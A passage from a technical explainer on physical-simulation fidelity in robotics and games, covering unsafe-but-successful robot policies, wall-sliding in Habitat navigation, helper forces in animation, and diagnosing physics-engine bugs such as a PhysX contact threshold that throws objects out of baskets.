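| Downward slip of a held object | 2 cm |
| Torque at any joint | 87 N·m |
| Contact between parts of the arm | None allowed |

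The limits come from outside sources, such as hardware limits and a standard for contact between robots and people. Each rule applies only to tasks where it makes sense; the tilt rule, for example, doesn't apply to putting a bottle into a wine rack, which requires tilting it.

Each violation of a numerical limit also gets a severity between 0 and 1:

severity = min(1, excess over the limit / distance from the limit to a "severe" value)

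For forces, the severe value is 400 newtons. A contact of 201 newtons has a severity of 0.005, and one of 500 newtons has the maximum severity of 1.

Fifteen of the LIBERO policies succeeded in more than 90% of trials, yet each broke a rule in 18 to 28% of trials. In the kitchen, 38 to 56% of each policy's successes were unsafe. The most successful kitchen policy, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, completed 82% of its trials but ranked sixth of nine for safety. Violations occurred in 58% of failed trials and 22% of successful ones, so success and safety are somewhat correlated. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), which uses its own 66 scenarios, also finds that unsafe successes are common even among the strongest models, and that weaker models fail more dangerously.

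The task itself may cause some of the violations. When the robot had to move an object from a drawer to the counter, every policy broke a rule in every successful trial. Either the task can't be done without such contact, or none of the policies has learned to avoid it, and the figures alone don't show which.

The force results also depend on the simulator. On LIBERO, a typical force violation lasted a single control step, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that MuJoCo smooths short impacts. Shortening the contact time constant from 20 milliseconds to 4 could turn a 60-newton impact into a 300-newton violation without any change in the policy. Tilted and displaced objects are stronger evidence because they usually stayed that way for dozens of steps. In a small test with a physical arm, the researchers could check two kinds of rule on video, and 4 of 26 successful trials were unsafe.

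Fan and colleagues also used the rules for training. They collected 607 pairs of successful trials with the same starting state, one safe and one unsafe, and trained a policy called π0.5 to prefer the safe one. Across three training runs, the share of safe trials rose from 85% to an average of 91%, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. The test used the same eight rules as the training, so the gain doesn't show whether the policy also became safer in ways the rules don't cover.

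## Avatars and agents moved by rules instead of forces

A limit of 200 newtons on contact only makes sense if the simulator computes forces. Many virtual bodies are kinematic, which means a program moves them without using forces. The program calculates where the body should go next, checks whether something is in the way, and writes the corrected position into the scene. Many video-game avatars work this way, and so do many simulated robots that learn to find their way through buildings.

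### Collide and slide

The usual rule for a moving character has four steps:

1. Propose a displacement, such as 0.25 metres forward.
2. Move a simple outline of the body along that displacement and look for a collision on the way. The outline is often a capsule, an upright cylinder with rounded ends.
3. If there is a collision, stop the body at the obstacle. From the rest of the displacement, remove the part that points into the obstacle.
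4. Move the body along what is left and look for further collisions.

If s is the remaining displacement and n is an arrow of length one that points out of the wall, the third step computes

s_new = s − (s · n) n

If an avatar touching a wall takes a 0.25-metre step at 45 degrees to it, the step has a component of 17.7 centimetres into the wall and an equal component along it. The rule deletes the component into the wall, so the avatar slides 17.7 centimetres, or 71% of the intended distance. An avatar that walks straight at the wall stops, and one that meets it at 10 degrees loses less than 2% of its step.

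NVIDIA's *Character Controllers*, from the PhysX documentation, calls this method "collide and slide" and describes its use in early games such as Doom and Quake. Quake II's source code, in Id Software's *qcommon\pmove.c*, repeats the test up to four times per update. In a corner between two walls, the player moves along the line where the walls meet, and a third surface stops the player.

The wall exerts no friction. Under Coulomb's law, friction depends on how hard the body presses on the wall, and a kinematic body exerts no force. If a force pushed the body into the wall at 45 degrees, a friction coefficient of 0.5 would cancel half of the push along the wall, and a coefficient of 1 would hold the body still. The Quake II file contains a version of the rule that removes extra speed at walls, about 35% at this angle, but the programmers disabled it.

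People can still mistake the rule for friction. In *Can I disable friction on move_and_slide()?*, a post on the Godot game engine's forum, a developer asks why a character slows from 4 to about 3.5 metres per second along a wall. The rule removes the part of the velocity that points into the wall, which is enough to explain the slowdown. At an angle of 29 degrees to the wall, a character moving at 4 metres per second would keep about 3.5.

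### Why games use it

If a wall simply stopped the avatar, players would get stuck whenever they brushed against it. Godot's *Using CharacterBody2D/3D* warns that an obstacle "acts like glue" if the avatar doesn't slide along it.

NVIDIA's documentation lists other problems that forces would cause. A character needs unlimited friction to stand still on a ramp but none to walk up it, because players don't want to slow down. It also should not bounce when it lands, tip over, or leave the ground when it reaches the top of a slope. Developers can make a physics engine do all this, but they then spend much of their time disabling its physics.

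Further rules move the character over steps in place of legs. *Controllers*, the manual of the open-source physics engine Rapier, describes two of them. The character jumps instantly to the top of a step if the step is low enough and has enough room on top. On the way down, the character is pulled to the ground whenever the gap beneath it is small. Any leg movement the player sees is an animation added separately.

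The avatar's effect on other objects also needs a rule. According to *Character Controller*, from the manual of O3DE, another game engine, a kinematic character behaves as if it had infinite mass when an object hits it. In Rapier, a character that walks into a loose crate generally doesn't move it, because the engine keeps a small gap around the character, so the two never touch. The developer can turn on an option that pushes the crate.

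### Robots that learned to slide

Habitat is a simulator in which agents learn to navigate scanned buildings. It keeps the agent on a navigation mesh, which marks where on the floor a cylinder of the robot's size fits, and doesn't compute forces on the agent. In Habitat's 2019 competition, an agent that stepped into a wall slid along it.

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2020) tested whether policies that do better in Habitat also do better on a physical robot, in this case a LoCoBot, which has wheels and is 35 centimetres wide. The robot was given the distance and direction to a goal and had to reach it by driving forward 0.25 metres at a time or turning by 30 degrees. A trial succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal.

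The researchers trained nine policies, three for each kind of camera input: colour, depth, and depth estimated from colour. For each kind, they trained one policy with sliding and no motor noise, and two without sliding but with different amounts of noise. They trained each policy for 500 million steps in 72 scanned buildings.

The test used a 6.5 by 10 metre laboratory with cardboard boxes in three arrangements. The team scanned each arrangement and loaded it into Habitat. Every policy then made five trips per arrangement, three times each, in both the laboratory and the simulated copy. That gave 405 real trials, which took about 40 hours, and 405 simulated ones.

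With the competition's settings, almost all the policies succeeded in nearly every simulated trial, but their success on the robot varied widely. Kadian and colleagues found that policies had learned to drive into walls and slide around obstacles. The real robot can't slide this way because its bump sensors stop it on contact.

The path-weighted score, which the researchers used alongside plain success, made this worse. It multiplies success by the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken. Habitat measured each step as a straight line from its start to its end, so a slide of 10 centimetres along one wall and 10 along the next, around a corner, counted as 14 centimetres instead of 20. The straight line ran through the corner, where the robot could not go, so a policy could appear to beat the shortest possible route.

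### The Sim-vs-Real Correlation Coefficient

To measure how well a simulator predicts real results, Kadian and colleagues defined the Sim-vs-Real Correlation Coefficient (SRCC). If policy i scores s_i in simulation and r_i on the robot, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all policies, then

SRCC = Σ (s_i − s̄)(r_i − r̄) / √[ Σ (s_i − s̄)² × Σ (r_i − r̄)² ]

The SRCC is the Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores. It is 1 if the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line and close to 0 if they have no linear relation. The scores don't have to agree, so a simulator that halved every real score would have an SRCC of 1 and still be useful for choosing the best policy.

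The researchers tried 22 settings for the simulated tests, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of motor noise. The best setting had neither sliding nor noise:

| | Competition settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|
| SRCC for success | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| SRCC for the path-weighted score | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of policies ranked in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

The competition had no motor noise either, so the two columns differ only in sliding.

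With only nine policies, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.55 to 0.75 for the first correlation and 0.41 to 0.97 for the second. Even these ranges are too narrow, because the policies share a training algorithm and are not independent. The researchers also chose the best settings using the same nine policies that they used to report the result, in a single room. The value of 0.18 is also low because almost every policy scores close to 100% in simulation, so small chance differences between scores largely determine the correlation.

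Kadian and colleagues' laboratory results are milder than their statement that sliding policies "fail disastrously" in the real world. The three policies trained with sliding had an average path-weighted score of 0.61 on the robot, compared with 0.55 for the other six. (The six had also trained with motor noise, so the comparison doesn't isolate sliding.) In a larger simulated test in furnished buildings, turning sliding off cut the three policies' scores from 0.56–0.66 to 0.32–0.36. The laboratory room held only a few boxes, so there were probably few situations where sliding would have helped the robot.

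The best setting had no motor noise, even though real motors are never exact. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their noise model was wrong. Sadek, Bono and colleagues (*An in-depth experimental study of sensor usage and visual reasoning*, 2021) ran LoCoBots in a French castle and found that simulated motor noise could lower simulation scores below the real robot's.

### Sliding in later navigation research

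Some researchers turned sliding off soon afterwards, including Truong, Chernova and Batra (2021), in *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents*. *Autonomous Embodied Agents* (2025) describes an agent that tended to hit obstacles during training because it could slide past them. Once contact blocked its forward motion, the agent became more cautious.

Sliding remains Habitat's default, however. In *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025) examined published code and found that most projects turn it off, with a couple of exceptions. One was an agent that had to find the place shown in a photograph and did surprisingly well with a small neural network. When Monaci and colleagues trained and tested this design with sliding, it succeeded in 83.6% of trials, compared with 31.7% when sliding was off in both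 phases. Without sliding, the success rate of a larger network that had first learned to compare images fell only from 90.5% to 81.7%.

Some of the small network's skill did not depend on sliding. After training with sliding, it still succeeded in 54.6% of trials without it, and in 65.7% after some further training without sliding, compared with 31.7% for the agent that had never slid. Monaci and colleagues suspect that an agent without sliding gets stuck so often early in training that it rarely sees the goal, and so doesn't learn to recognise it. Sliding may therefore be useful early in training even for a robot, provided that the later training and the tests exclude it. The larger network did not benefit from starting with sliding. It reached 79.6%, slightly less than when it trained without sliding throughout.

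In navigation by spoken or written instructions, sliding is still common. Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, tested six published agents on 1,839 routes, with sliding and then without, and did not retrain them:

| Agent | Success with sliding | Success without | Successes with sliding that included contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 67.5% | 31.4% | 56.8% |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% | 50.5% | 41.7% |
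| ETPNav | 56.9% | 41.5% | 40.2% |
| StreamVLN | 56.0% | 27.7% | 38.5% |
| CMA | 30.2% | 12.1% | 40.9% |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1% | 10.4% | 41.5% |

OmniNav ranks first among agents with sliding on but third with it off. Of the papers Pham and colleagues surveyed that report standard results for this task, only three state whether sliding was on. Some programs detect contact by checking whether the agent failed to move. With sliding on, this method missed the contact in 78 to 88% of the trials where contact occurred, because a sliding agent still moves.

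Without sliding, the agents often pressed against the same spot repeatedly. Pham and colleagues added a simple guard that blocks a forward step if the same step has failed before or if the depth camera shows an obstacle, and then turns the agent towards free space. Success without sliding rose by 7 to 29 percentage points for the five agents they tried it on, and OmniNav's success rate recovered to 60.7%. Much of the original loss therefore came from the agents lacking the skill of turning away from a wall, which sliding had made unnecessary. The researchers haven't tried the guard on a physical robot.

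Habitat also handles blocking with a rule. It computes no contact force, so it can't distinguish a light touch from a crash. A real robot that hits something may scrape along a wall, turn slightly or push a chair aside. *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection* (2026) instead trains a wheeled robot in Isaac Lab, which computes forces, and ends the trial when a contact force exceeds 200 newtons.

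New simulators still offer sliding. *Image2Sim* (2026), a navigation simulator, includes it and calls it "physically plausible". A policy can rely on sliding without error if its avatar will only act in a virtual world with the same rule. But if the avatar stands in for a robot, the simulated walls must affect it as real walls will affect the robot.

### Characters with simulated motors or muscles

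The simplest way to animate a walking avatar is to play back the joint angles of a recorded actor. The feet then often slide over the floor, which animators call foot skating. If the actor walked at 1.4 metres per second and the game moves the avatar at 1.6, a foot that should stay planted for 0.6 seconds slides 12 centimetres. Collide and slide makes foot skating worse, because the legs play the full step even when a wall blocks part of it. When the avatar takes its 0.25-metre step into the wall at 45 degrees, the planted foot slides 17.7 centimetres away from the wall. Playback also lets a hand pass through a table that was not there during the recording.

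A physics-based character instead has masses, joints and contacts like a simulated robot. Motors turn its joints, or simulated muscles, which are harder to control because a muscle can only pull and needs time to build up force. The recording contains no forces, so a policy has to learn which ones reproduce the motion. A typical imitation reward is

r = exp(−2 Σ (angle − recorded angle)²)

where the sum runs over all joint angles. If 20 angles are each off by 0.1 radians, the reward is 0.67, and at 0.3 radians it is only 0.03. A character lying on its back could still move its legs correctly, so designers usually also compare the position and tilt of the trunk, and end the trial after a fall.

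Physics simulation reduces foot skating and overlap but doesn't eliminate them. Soft friction still lets a foot creep, and limbs pass through each other if the builder has switched off contact between them.

### Helper forces

Sometimes the character can't follow the recording at all, because its body differs from the actor's or because the actor leaned on something that is missing from the scene. Motors and muscles only push parts of the body against each other. They can't move the centre of mass without help from outside, for which a real body has gravity and contact:

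mass × acceleration = weight + contact forces

Some animation systems add a helper force to the right-hand side of the equations of motion, usually at the pelvis. As with the movement force that made box surfing possible, no object in the scene exerts this force or receives an equal and opposite reaction.

Suppose the actor jumps 50 centimetres high, but the simulated character, which weighs 70 kilograms, takes off with only enough speed to reach 40. A constant upward force of 137 newtons, a fifth of the character's weight, raises the jump to 50. But the character then stays in the air for 0.71 seconds, compared with 0.64 for a real jump of that height, so it appears to float. A helper can also apply a torque, and 69 newton-metres will keep the character from falling when its centre of mass is 10 centimetres in front of its toes, a pose that no person could hold.

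Several measures can reveal such faults, but each has a blind spot:

| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Foot skating | Horizontal movement of a foot that is close to the floor | A foot that glides just above the height limit |
| Penetration | Depth of the body inside the floor or an object | A character that hovers above the floor |
| Floating | Height of the lowest point when the character should be standing | A foot that touches the floor and slides |
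| Helper force | Average force as a share of body weight | One hard push in a long recording |

Raising the whole character by 2 centimetres can remove both its penetration and its measured skating, so these numbers are meaningful only together. None of the first three would detect the leaning character.

Whether a helper force is acceptable depends on what the motion is for. In a film or a game, it does no harm if viewers don't notice it. In a study of knee load during landing, it would spoil the result even if the motion looked perfect, because it carries part of the weight. A physical robot has nothing that could supply the force, but the force can still be useful early in the robot's training, for example to hold up a humanoid that can't yet stand, if the designer gradually reduces it to zero and then continues training without it.

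## Finding simulator errors with tests, replays and audits

A developer can find some simulator errors within minutes, before any training, by simulating scenes simple enough that a formula gives the right answer. Other errors appear only in crowded scenes or rare positions, and finding them requires an automated search or a detailed recording of every physics step.

### Scenes with known answers

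Abderezaei, Nechyporenko and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Accurate Rigid-Body Dynamics in Particle-Based Simulation*, tested engines on seven scenes. A box slides across a floor under a constant push, turns under a constant torque, and slides down a slope. The Stanford Bunny, an irregular shape that graphics researchers often use, does the same three things. In the last scene, a rod pushes a box. For the slope, the distance after time t is

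x = ½ (g sin θ − μ g cos θ) t²

The slope has an angle of 22.5 degrees and a friction coefficient of 0.4, so friction almost cancels gravity's pull along the slope and the box accelerates at only 0.13 metres per second squared. If the simulated friction were 1% too strong, the acceleration would fall by 28%. On a 45-degree slope, the same error would reduce it by less than 1%. A slope that is barely steep enough for sliding is therefore a sensitive test of friction.

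The tests last ten simulated seconds because some errors grow slowly. One version of the researchers' own solver calculated velocities by subtracting two nearly equal positions, which magnifies rounding errors. The box was 0.2 millimetres off after two seconds and 1.33 metres off after ten. MuJoCo, which they ran on a graphics card through Newton, kept the position errors small, but the bunny began to tumble on both the floor and the slope, and the box tumbled when the push was strong. Abderezaei and colleagues suspect that the strong push required a time step shorter than the 1 millisecond they used.

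A test also needs a limit that separates a pass from a failure. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PhysCodeBench*, check simulation programs that language models write, and allow an error of 5% in the acceleration of a falling body, in total momentum and in the energy after an elastic collision. The first two rows of this table use their limit. The others are reasonable starting values for a robot that handles small objects:

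| Scene | Correct result | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Body dropped from rest | Falls 1.23 m in 0.5 s | Acceleration within 5% of g |
| Two balls collide without gravity | Total momentum stays the same | Changes by less than 5% |
| Block on a 30° slope, μ = 0.4 | Slides 0.75 m in 1 s | Within 5% |
| Block on a 20° slope, μ = 0.4 | Stays still | Moves less than 1 mm in 10 s |
| Pendulum without damping | Energy stays the same | Changes by less than 1% in 10 s |
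| Can at rest in a basket | Stays still | Slower than 1 cm/s, overlap below 1 mm |

With MuJoCo's default softness and a round friction cone, a block on four corners would creep about 4 millimetres down the 20-degree slope in ten seconds, so this setup would fail the test. Whether the creep matters depends on the task, but the developer would know about it before training.

A 5% limit is loose for momentum. *Dojo* (2022) reports that its engine, also called Dojo, conserves momentum to within rounding error when simulating an astronaut moving at random in empty space. An engine that lost 4% of the momentum in every collision would pass the 5% test, but the losses would add up to a large error over a long game of billiards.

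### Halving the step

When no formula exists, the developer can run the same scene with shorter and shorter steps. A body that falls for half a second shows the usual pattern, here with semi-implicit Euler:

| Physics step | Distance fallen | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 123.61 cm | |
| 2 ms | 123.12 cm | 0.49 cm |
| 1 ms | 122.87 cm | 0.25 cm |

The error is proportional to the time step, so halving the step halves the error. The last change therefore equals the remaining error, and subtracting it once more gives the exact answer, 122.6 centimetres. In Dojo's astronaut test, energy also oscillates less as the time step gets shorter.

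If the changes don't shrink, the step is still too long or the scene is too sensitive for this method. A ball that hits the edge of a cube slightly earlier can bounce in a very different direction. For sensitive scenes, the developer has to compare averages over many runs, after checking how much the average varies when nothing has changed.

Halving the time step exposes only errors that depend on its size. A can simulated with the wrong mass will behave just as incorrectly with a 1-millisecond step as with a 4-millisecond step.

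### Running the same scene in two engines

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *GAUGE*, built the same scenes in Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton and also filmed the real objects with motion-capture cameras, 20 times per scene. They measured sizes, masses and friction in the laboratory and left all other settings at their defaults. In the results below, 1 means that the simulated path differs from the average real path by as much as a typical single real trial does:

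| Scene | Isaac Sim (PhysX) | Genesis | Newton (MuJoCo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cube on a slope | 0.61 | 0.58 | 1.95 |
| Metal cube on a turntable | 0.17 | 0.57 | 20.0 |
| Bouncing rubber ball | 15.6 | 22.5 | 22.7 |

On the turntable, Newton's results differ greatly from those of the other two engines. From that difference alone, a developer could infer that at least one engine is wrong, but not which one. The real measurements suggest that the error is in Newton.

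Two engines can also agree and both be wrong. In Newton's cradle, a row of hanging steel balls, the last ball should fly off with almost all the momentum of the first. In a real cradle, it received 93%. In Isaac Sim it received a fifth of the real amount, and in the Newton engine about a quarter, while Genesis produced no usable run. Default settings may explain part of the shortfall, since MuJoCo's default contacts are damped so strongly that objects hardly bounce.

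Comparing engines automatically is difficult for the same reason. Xiao, Liu and Wang (2023) considered it in *PHYFU* but decided against it because engines use different models and advance time differently. A program that reported every difference would mostly report design choices.

### Alarms for speed, overlap and energy

In any scene, an object that nothing pushes can't move faster than free fall allows, which is √(2gh), or 4.4 metres per second after a drop of 1 metre. Zhou and colleagues applied this rule to 13 difficult contact scenes that contained no robot and counted any speed above 1.5 times this limit as an engine error. MuJoCo passed all 13. PhysX failed one, in which a heavy cube landed on a light one. The cubes overlapped by up to 32 millimetres, and the light cube shot out at 63 metres per second, almost five times the free-fall speed. The same two cubes came to rest in Rigid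 IPC, a slower engine that guarantees that bodies never intersect.

An overlap can only grow as fast as the bodies approach each other. Two bodies approaching at 0.2 metres per second can gain at most 0.8 millimetres of overlap in a 4-millisecond step. If the engine reports that the overlap grew by 20 millimetres in that step, the report must be wrong.

A sudden jump in an object's energy can also reveal a simulator error. The 10-gram can that PhysX threw out of RoboTwin's basket gained 2.4 joules in one step, while lifting it one metre takes only 0.1 joules.

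These alarms are harder to use when a robot is in the scene, because the robot may push or throw things. In RoboLab, a collection of robot tasks that runs on PhysX, Zhou and colleagues found that an alarm for any object moving faster than 1 metre per second would go off in 43% of trials, but only a tenth of those trials contained a real simulator error.

### Automated searches for bugs

Fuzzing tests software by automatically generating thousands of inputs and looking for wrong results. In a physics engine, it's hard to recognise a wrong result without knowing the right one. PhyFu, a program by Xiao and colleagues, uses a general property of motion without friction: two different starting states can't lead to the same final state under the same forces. It takes a valid starting state, changes it slightly, and then adjusts the change to bring the two final states together. If the final states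 match but the starting states still differ, the engine has made an error.

PhyFu makes these adjustments using the engine's own gradients, which measure how the result would change with the starting state. Correct gradients should bring the two final states closer together at every adjustment. If the final states don't move closer, the gradients are wrong, and any robot controller trained with them will learn from those errors.

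Xiao and colleagues tested four engines (Brax, Warp, Taichi and Nimble) in two scenes each, with 10,000 inputs per scene. Of the 80,000 inputs, 5,932 produced an error. Many inputs can trigger the same bug, so this is not a count of bugs. With help from the developers, the researchers traced seven bugs, two of which the developers had fixed by publication. They list 341 of the inputs as possible false alarms.

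One bug, in Nimble, applied each impulse twice when several objects collided at the same moment, so their velocities changed by twice the correct amount. A ball that hits a wall at 1 metre per second and should rebound at the same speed would leave at 3 metres per second, with nine times the correct energy. Random inputs rarely produce simultaneous collisions, so PhyFu first tries states far from those that caused no error. This increased the number of errors it found by 13% to 195%, depending on the scene.

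The method can't test friction, so it misses some of the most important errors for robots. With friction, a block can start from different places at different speeds and stop at the same spot, so matching final states don't show that the earlier motion matched.

### Agents trained to find faults

Game developers train agents to find bugs. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that had to reach a goal in a game level. One wall had no collision mesh, and an agent quickly learned to walk through it, which a human tester who saw the wall might never try.

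Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, trained agents to score against the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. Reinforcement learning tends to settle on a single trick, so the researchers extended it to look for several. In one experiment, the method found six ways to score that resembled those human testers had found in sessions lasting hours. These exploited faults in the goalkeeper's behaviour, not in the physics.

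*Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) rewards agents for reaching situations they haven't seen before, not for a high score, so that they cover more of a game. Interconnects' *Using RL's exploitation to debug* suggests having an agent choose the objects and conveyor speeds that a warehouse robot has to deal with, and rewarding the agent more when the robot does worse. The essay says a couple of companies already do this, but gives no results.

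To test a physics engine, developers could reward an agent for producing energy that neither the motors nor gravity supplied. The agent would then search directly for errors like Nimble's doubled impulses or ejected cans, whether or not they help with any task.

### Objects thrown out of containers

In an October 2026 study, Zhou and colleagues investigated why trained policies failed. They built SimuGuard, a program that records every physics step of a trial and looks for contact artifacts, meaning motion that starts at a contact and that neither the robot's push nor gravity explains. The study focuses on RoboTwin, where they tested LingBot-VA, a policy that predicts future video together with its actions, on all 50 tasks and HyVLA, a vision-language-action model, on 11.

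Most of the artifacts occurred in five tasks in which the robot puts an object into a basket or stacks bowls. LingBot-VA failed 44 of its 260 trials on these tasks, and 40 of the 44 failures contained an artifact. On the other 45 tasks, only 12 of 146 failures did. For HyVLA, 6 of 10 failures on the five tasks contained an artifact, and none of the 38 failures on the other six tasks did. The can that left RoboTwin's basket at 22 metres per second is a typical case.

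RoboTwin's own scripted demonstrations failed in the same way, although the script has the exact position of every object. RoboTwin runs the script on each starting scene before testing a policy, and skips the scene if the script fails. In the can task, it skipped 22 scenes, and the demonstrations in 16 of them contained an artifact. Artifacts therefore affected which scenes counted towards the score.

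### How SimuGuard recognises an artifact

The detector applies three tests in turn:

1. *Sudden motion at a contact.* The object has touched something in the last 40 milliseconds, moves faster than 0.5 metres per second, and has changed its velocity by at least 0.35 metres per second in one 4-millisecond step. That is about nine times the acceleration of gravity. Within the next 240 milliseconds, it must also travel at least 4 centimetres and either fly freely or keep hitting its container violently.
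2. *Gravity.* The detector compares the object's peak speed with the free-fall speed for the height it has dropped, and keeps the event only if the ratio is above 1.5. After a drop of 10 centimetres, for instance, the object would have to be faster than 2.1 metres per second.
3. *Motion passed on by another object.* If the robot shoves a basket, the bread inside moves too. The detector discards the event unless the object moves at least 1.5 times as fast as whatever connected it to the robot.

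The gravity test removed all 20 false alarms in a task where the robot drops bottles into a bin. In 60 trials of six other tasks, it raised the detector's agreement with human reviewers from 39 trials to 58.

Five robotics engineers also watched short clips from the can task without knowing the detector's results. They judged the motion physically implausible in 37 of 40 clips with a detected artifact and in none of 20 clips that showed other fast motion.

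### Exact replay and reruns

To test whether an artifact caused a failure, the researchers had to repeat the trial with one thing changed and everything else identical. SimuGuard rebuilds the scene and applies the recorded motor commands, starting at the first physics step. In RoboTwin, the replays of 96 failed trials matched the recordings in every digit over 2.4 million steps.

PhysX can't restore a saved state exactly once bodies touch, and trials restarted from the middle drift apart by millimetres or centimetres, so every replay has to start from the beginning. In LIBERO, SimuGuard also has to restore the solver's warm start, because the benchmark's code changes it between steps. Without this restoration, none of 33 test replays matched. RoboTwin's success checks use the gripper opening that the policy commanded, and when the replay left this value out, only 7 of 12 outcomes matched.

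The researchers then replayed the can trials with artifacts and changed one setting 0.1 seconds before the first artifact. LingBot-VA had failed 21 of these trials:

| Change | Failures that became successes | Median peak speed of the can |
|---|---|---|
| PhysX looks for contacts within 1 mm of each shape instead of 10 mm | 19 of 21 | 0.9 m/s |
| Separation speed limited to 1 m/s | 18 of 21 | 1.4 m/s |
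| Can weighs 100 g instead of 10 g | 14 of 21 | 3.7 m/s |
| More solver iterations | 12 of 21 | 11.2 m/s |

The can ended up moving fastest with more solver iterations, because a more accurate solver removes the overlap more completely. A developer who saw a can fly out of a basket might well raise the iteration limit and make the problem worse. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues put the can at 300 positions in the basket, most of them with a real overlap. In PhysX, it flew out in 91% of cases at a median of 8.8 metres per second, or 16.8 with more iterations. In MuJoCo, which uses soft contacts, it flew out in 5%.

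The timing of the change matters because a change made from the first step alters the whole trial. When the researchers made the same changes that early, failures without artifacts also turned into successes. As a control, they briefly limited the separation speed in 133 trials without artifacts, and no outcome changed.

### The cause in PhysX

The recordings showed that the overlap was false. At the onset of 99 artifacts in the can task, PhysX reported a median overlap of 21.5 millimetres between the can and the basket. In the 35 trials traced in detail, the two were a median of 15 millimetres apart when the step began, and the can moved less than a millimetre during the step.

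The error starts in GJK, the algorithm that finds the closest points of two convex pieces. GJK works with triangles, and a triangle whose corners lie almost on a line can spoil its calculations. PhysX 5.3.1, the version in RoboTwin, therefore discards a triangle with corners a, b and c if

|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³

with lengths in metres. The left side is the square of twice the triangle's area, so PhysX discards every triangle smaller than about 1.7 square centimetres, whatever its shape. A right triangle with two sides of 1.8 centimetres is already too small. The number 2⁻²³ is the rounding precision of 32-bit numbers and has nothing to do with the size of baskets. If the scene used centimetres, the left side would be 100 million times larger and the same triangle would pass.

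From there, the error grows in four steps:

1. GJK continues with one edge of the discarded triangle, makes no more progress, and returns two points that are not the closest.
2. PhysX looks for the faces that contain these points. On one of the pieces, it picks a face on the far side, so the contact normal points the wrong way.
3. It measures the distance to that face and gets the gap plus the thickness of the piece, but with a negative sign, which means overlap. In the trial in which the can reached 22 metres per second, pieces 21 millimetres apart had a reported overlap of 27.5 millimetres.
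4. The solver removes the overlap within the step. For 21.5 millimetres in 4 milliseconds, that takes 5.4 metres per second. The can's velocity actually changed by 4.4.

Zhou and colleagues confirmed this outside the simulator by giving PhysX's contact code the recorded positions for 20 false contacts and 4 real ones. Version 5.3.1 returned all 24. With version 5.4.0's threshold of 2⁻⁴⁶, the code returned only the 4 real contacts, at the same depth as before.

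### What the repair changed

The researchers then changed this one number in RoboTwin's copy of PhysX and ran new trials, in which the policies could react to what happened. On the five tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 trials, compared with 89 in the original engine, and the number of trials with an artifact fell from 12 to 0. On 39 other tasks, its success rate hardly changed (719 of 780 trials, compared with 721 in the original engine).

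The rise from 89 to 98 may be due to chance. In the 83 starting scenes shared by both sets of trials, LingBot-VA succeeded in 8 only with the repair and in 2 only without it. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine. The evidence for HyVLA is stronger because it comes from more trials. Across 300 trials in each engine, its successes rose from 269 to 290 and its trials with an artifact fell from 40 to 1.

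### Why corrected scores disagree

A benchmark that can't repair its engine could try to correct the score instead. LingBot-VA succeeded in 216 of its 260 original trials on the five tasks, and 59 trials contained an artifact, 19 of them successes. If all 59 counted as failures, the success rate would be 75.8%, and if all counted as successes, 98.5%. Zhou and colleagues compared four scores within this range:

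| Score | LingBot-VA | HyVLA |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 83.1% | 90.0% |
| Replay of the affected trials with a brief limit on separation speed | 87.3% | 91.0% |
| Affected trials left out | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| New trials with the limit on throughout | 87.1% | 78.4% |

The replay keeps the recorded actions, so if the can originally flew away and the robot went after it, the replayed robot makes the same movements even though the can is still there. In the replays, 21 of the 40 failures became successes, but 10 of the 19 successes became failures.

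Leaving out the affected trials assumes that they were no harder than the rest. If artifacts mostly happen when the robot places the can badly, close to the wall, the resulting score is too high.

Keeping the limit on throughout changes the task. In one basket task, LingBot-VA's success rate fell from 90% to 50%, perhaps because the limit also weakens ordinary contacts, such as those between the fingers and an object.

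The repaired engine, the best available check, gave success rates of 98% for LingBot-VA and about 97% for HyVLA over all its trials. Leaving out the affected trials came much closer to both figures than the replay did, although Zhou and colleagues prefer the replay as their estimate. This may not hold for other benchmarks, but it suggests that replays are better for finding the cause of a failure than for estimating a success rate.

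Removing the affected trials also changes which policy leads, from HyVLA to LingBot-VA. The researchers compared the simulated rankings of five policies with their results on a real two-armed robot. The original engine ranked HyVLA first, but it came fourth on the robot. The repaired engine's ranking matched the robot's except for a tie for first place, and the correlation between simulated and real rankings rose from 0.40 to 0.97. However, each policy had only 30 real trials, and some places depended on a single success. HyVLA would move up to third in the repaired ranking if all 300 of its trials were used instead of the first 100.

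### Smaller effects on other benchmarks

Elsewhere, removing the trials with real artifacts changed the scores much less:

| Benchmark | Engine | Policy | Trials | Reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin, all tasks | PhysX | LingBot-VA | 2,060 | 90.8% | 93.0% |
| RoboLab | PhysX | π0.5 | 2,400 | 28.1% | 28.5% |
| RoboLab | PhysX | GR00T N1.7 | 2,400 | 8.8% | 9.1% |
| RoboDojo | PhysX | XR-1 | 40 | 40.0% | 48.5% |
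| LIBERO | MuJoCo | π0.5 | 400 | 95.2% | 95.5% |
| RoboCasa | MuJoCo | XR-1 | 300 | 61.7% | 62.7% |

The one large change, in RoboDojo, comes from only 40 trials. In 2,880 trials of eight other policies there, the correction changed no policy's rank. An artifact lowers the score only if the policy would otherwise have succeeded, so a policy that fails most of the time loses little.

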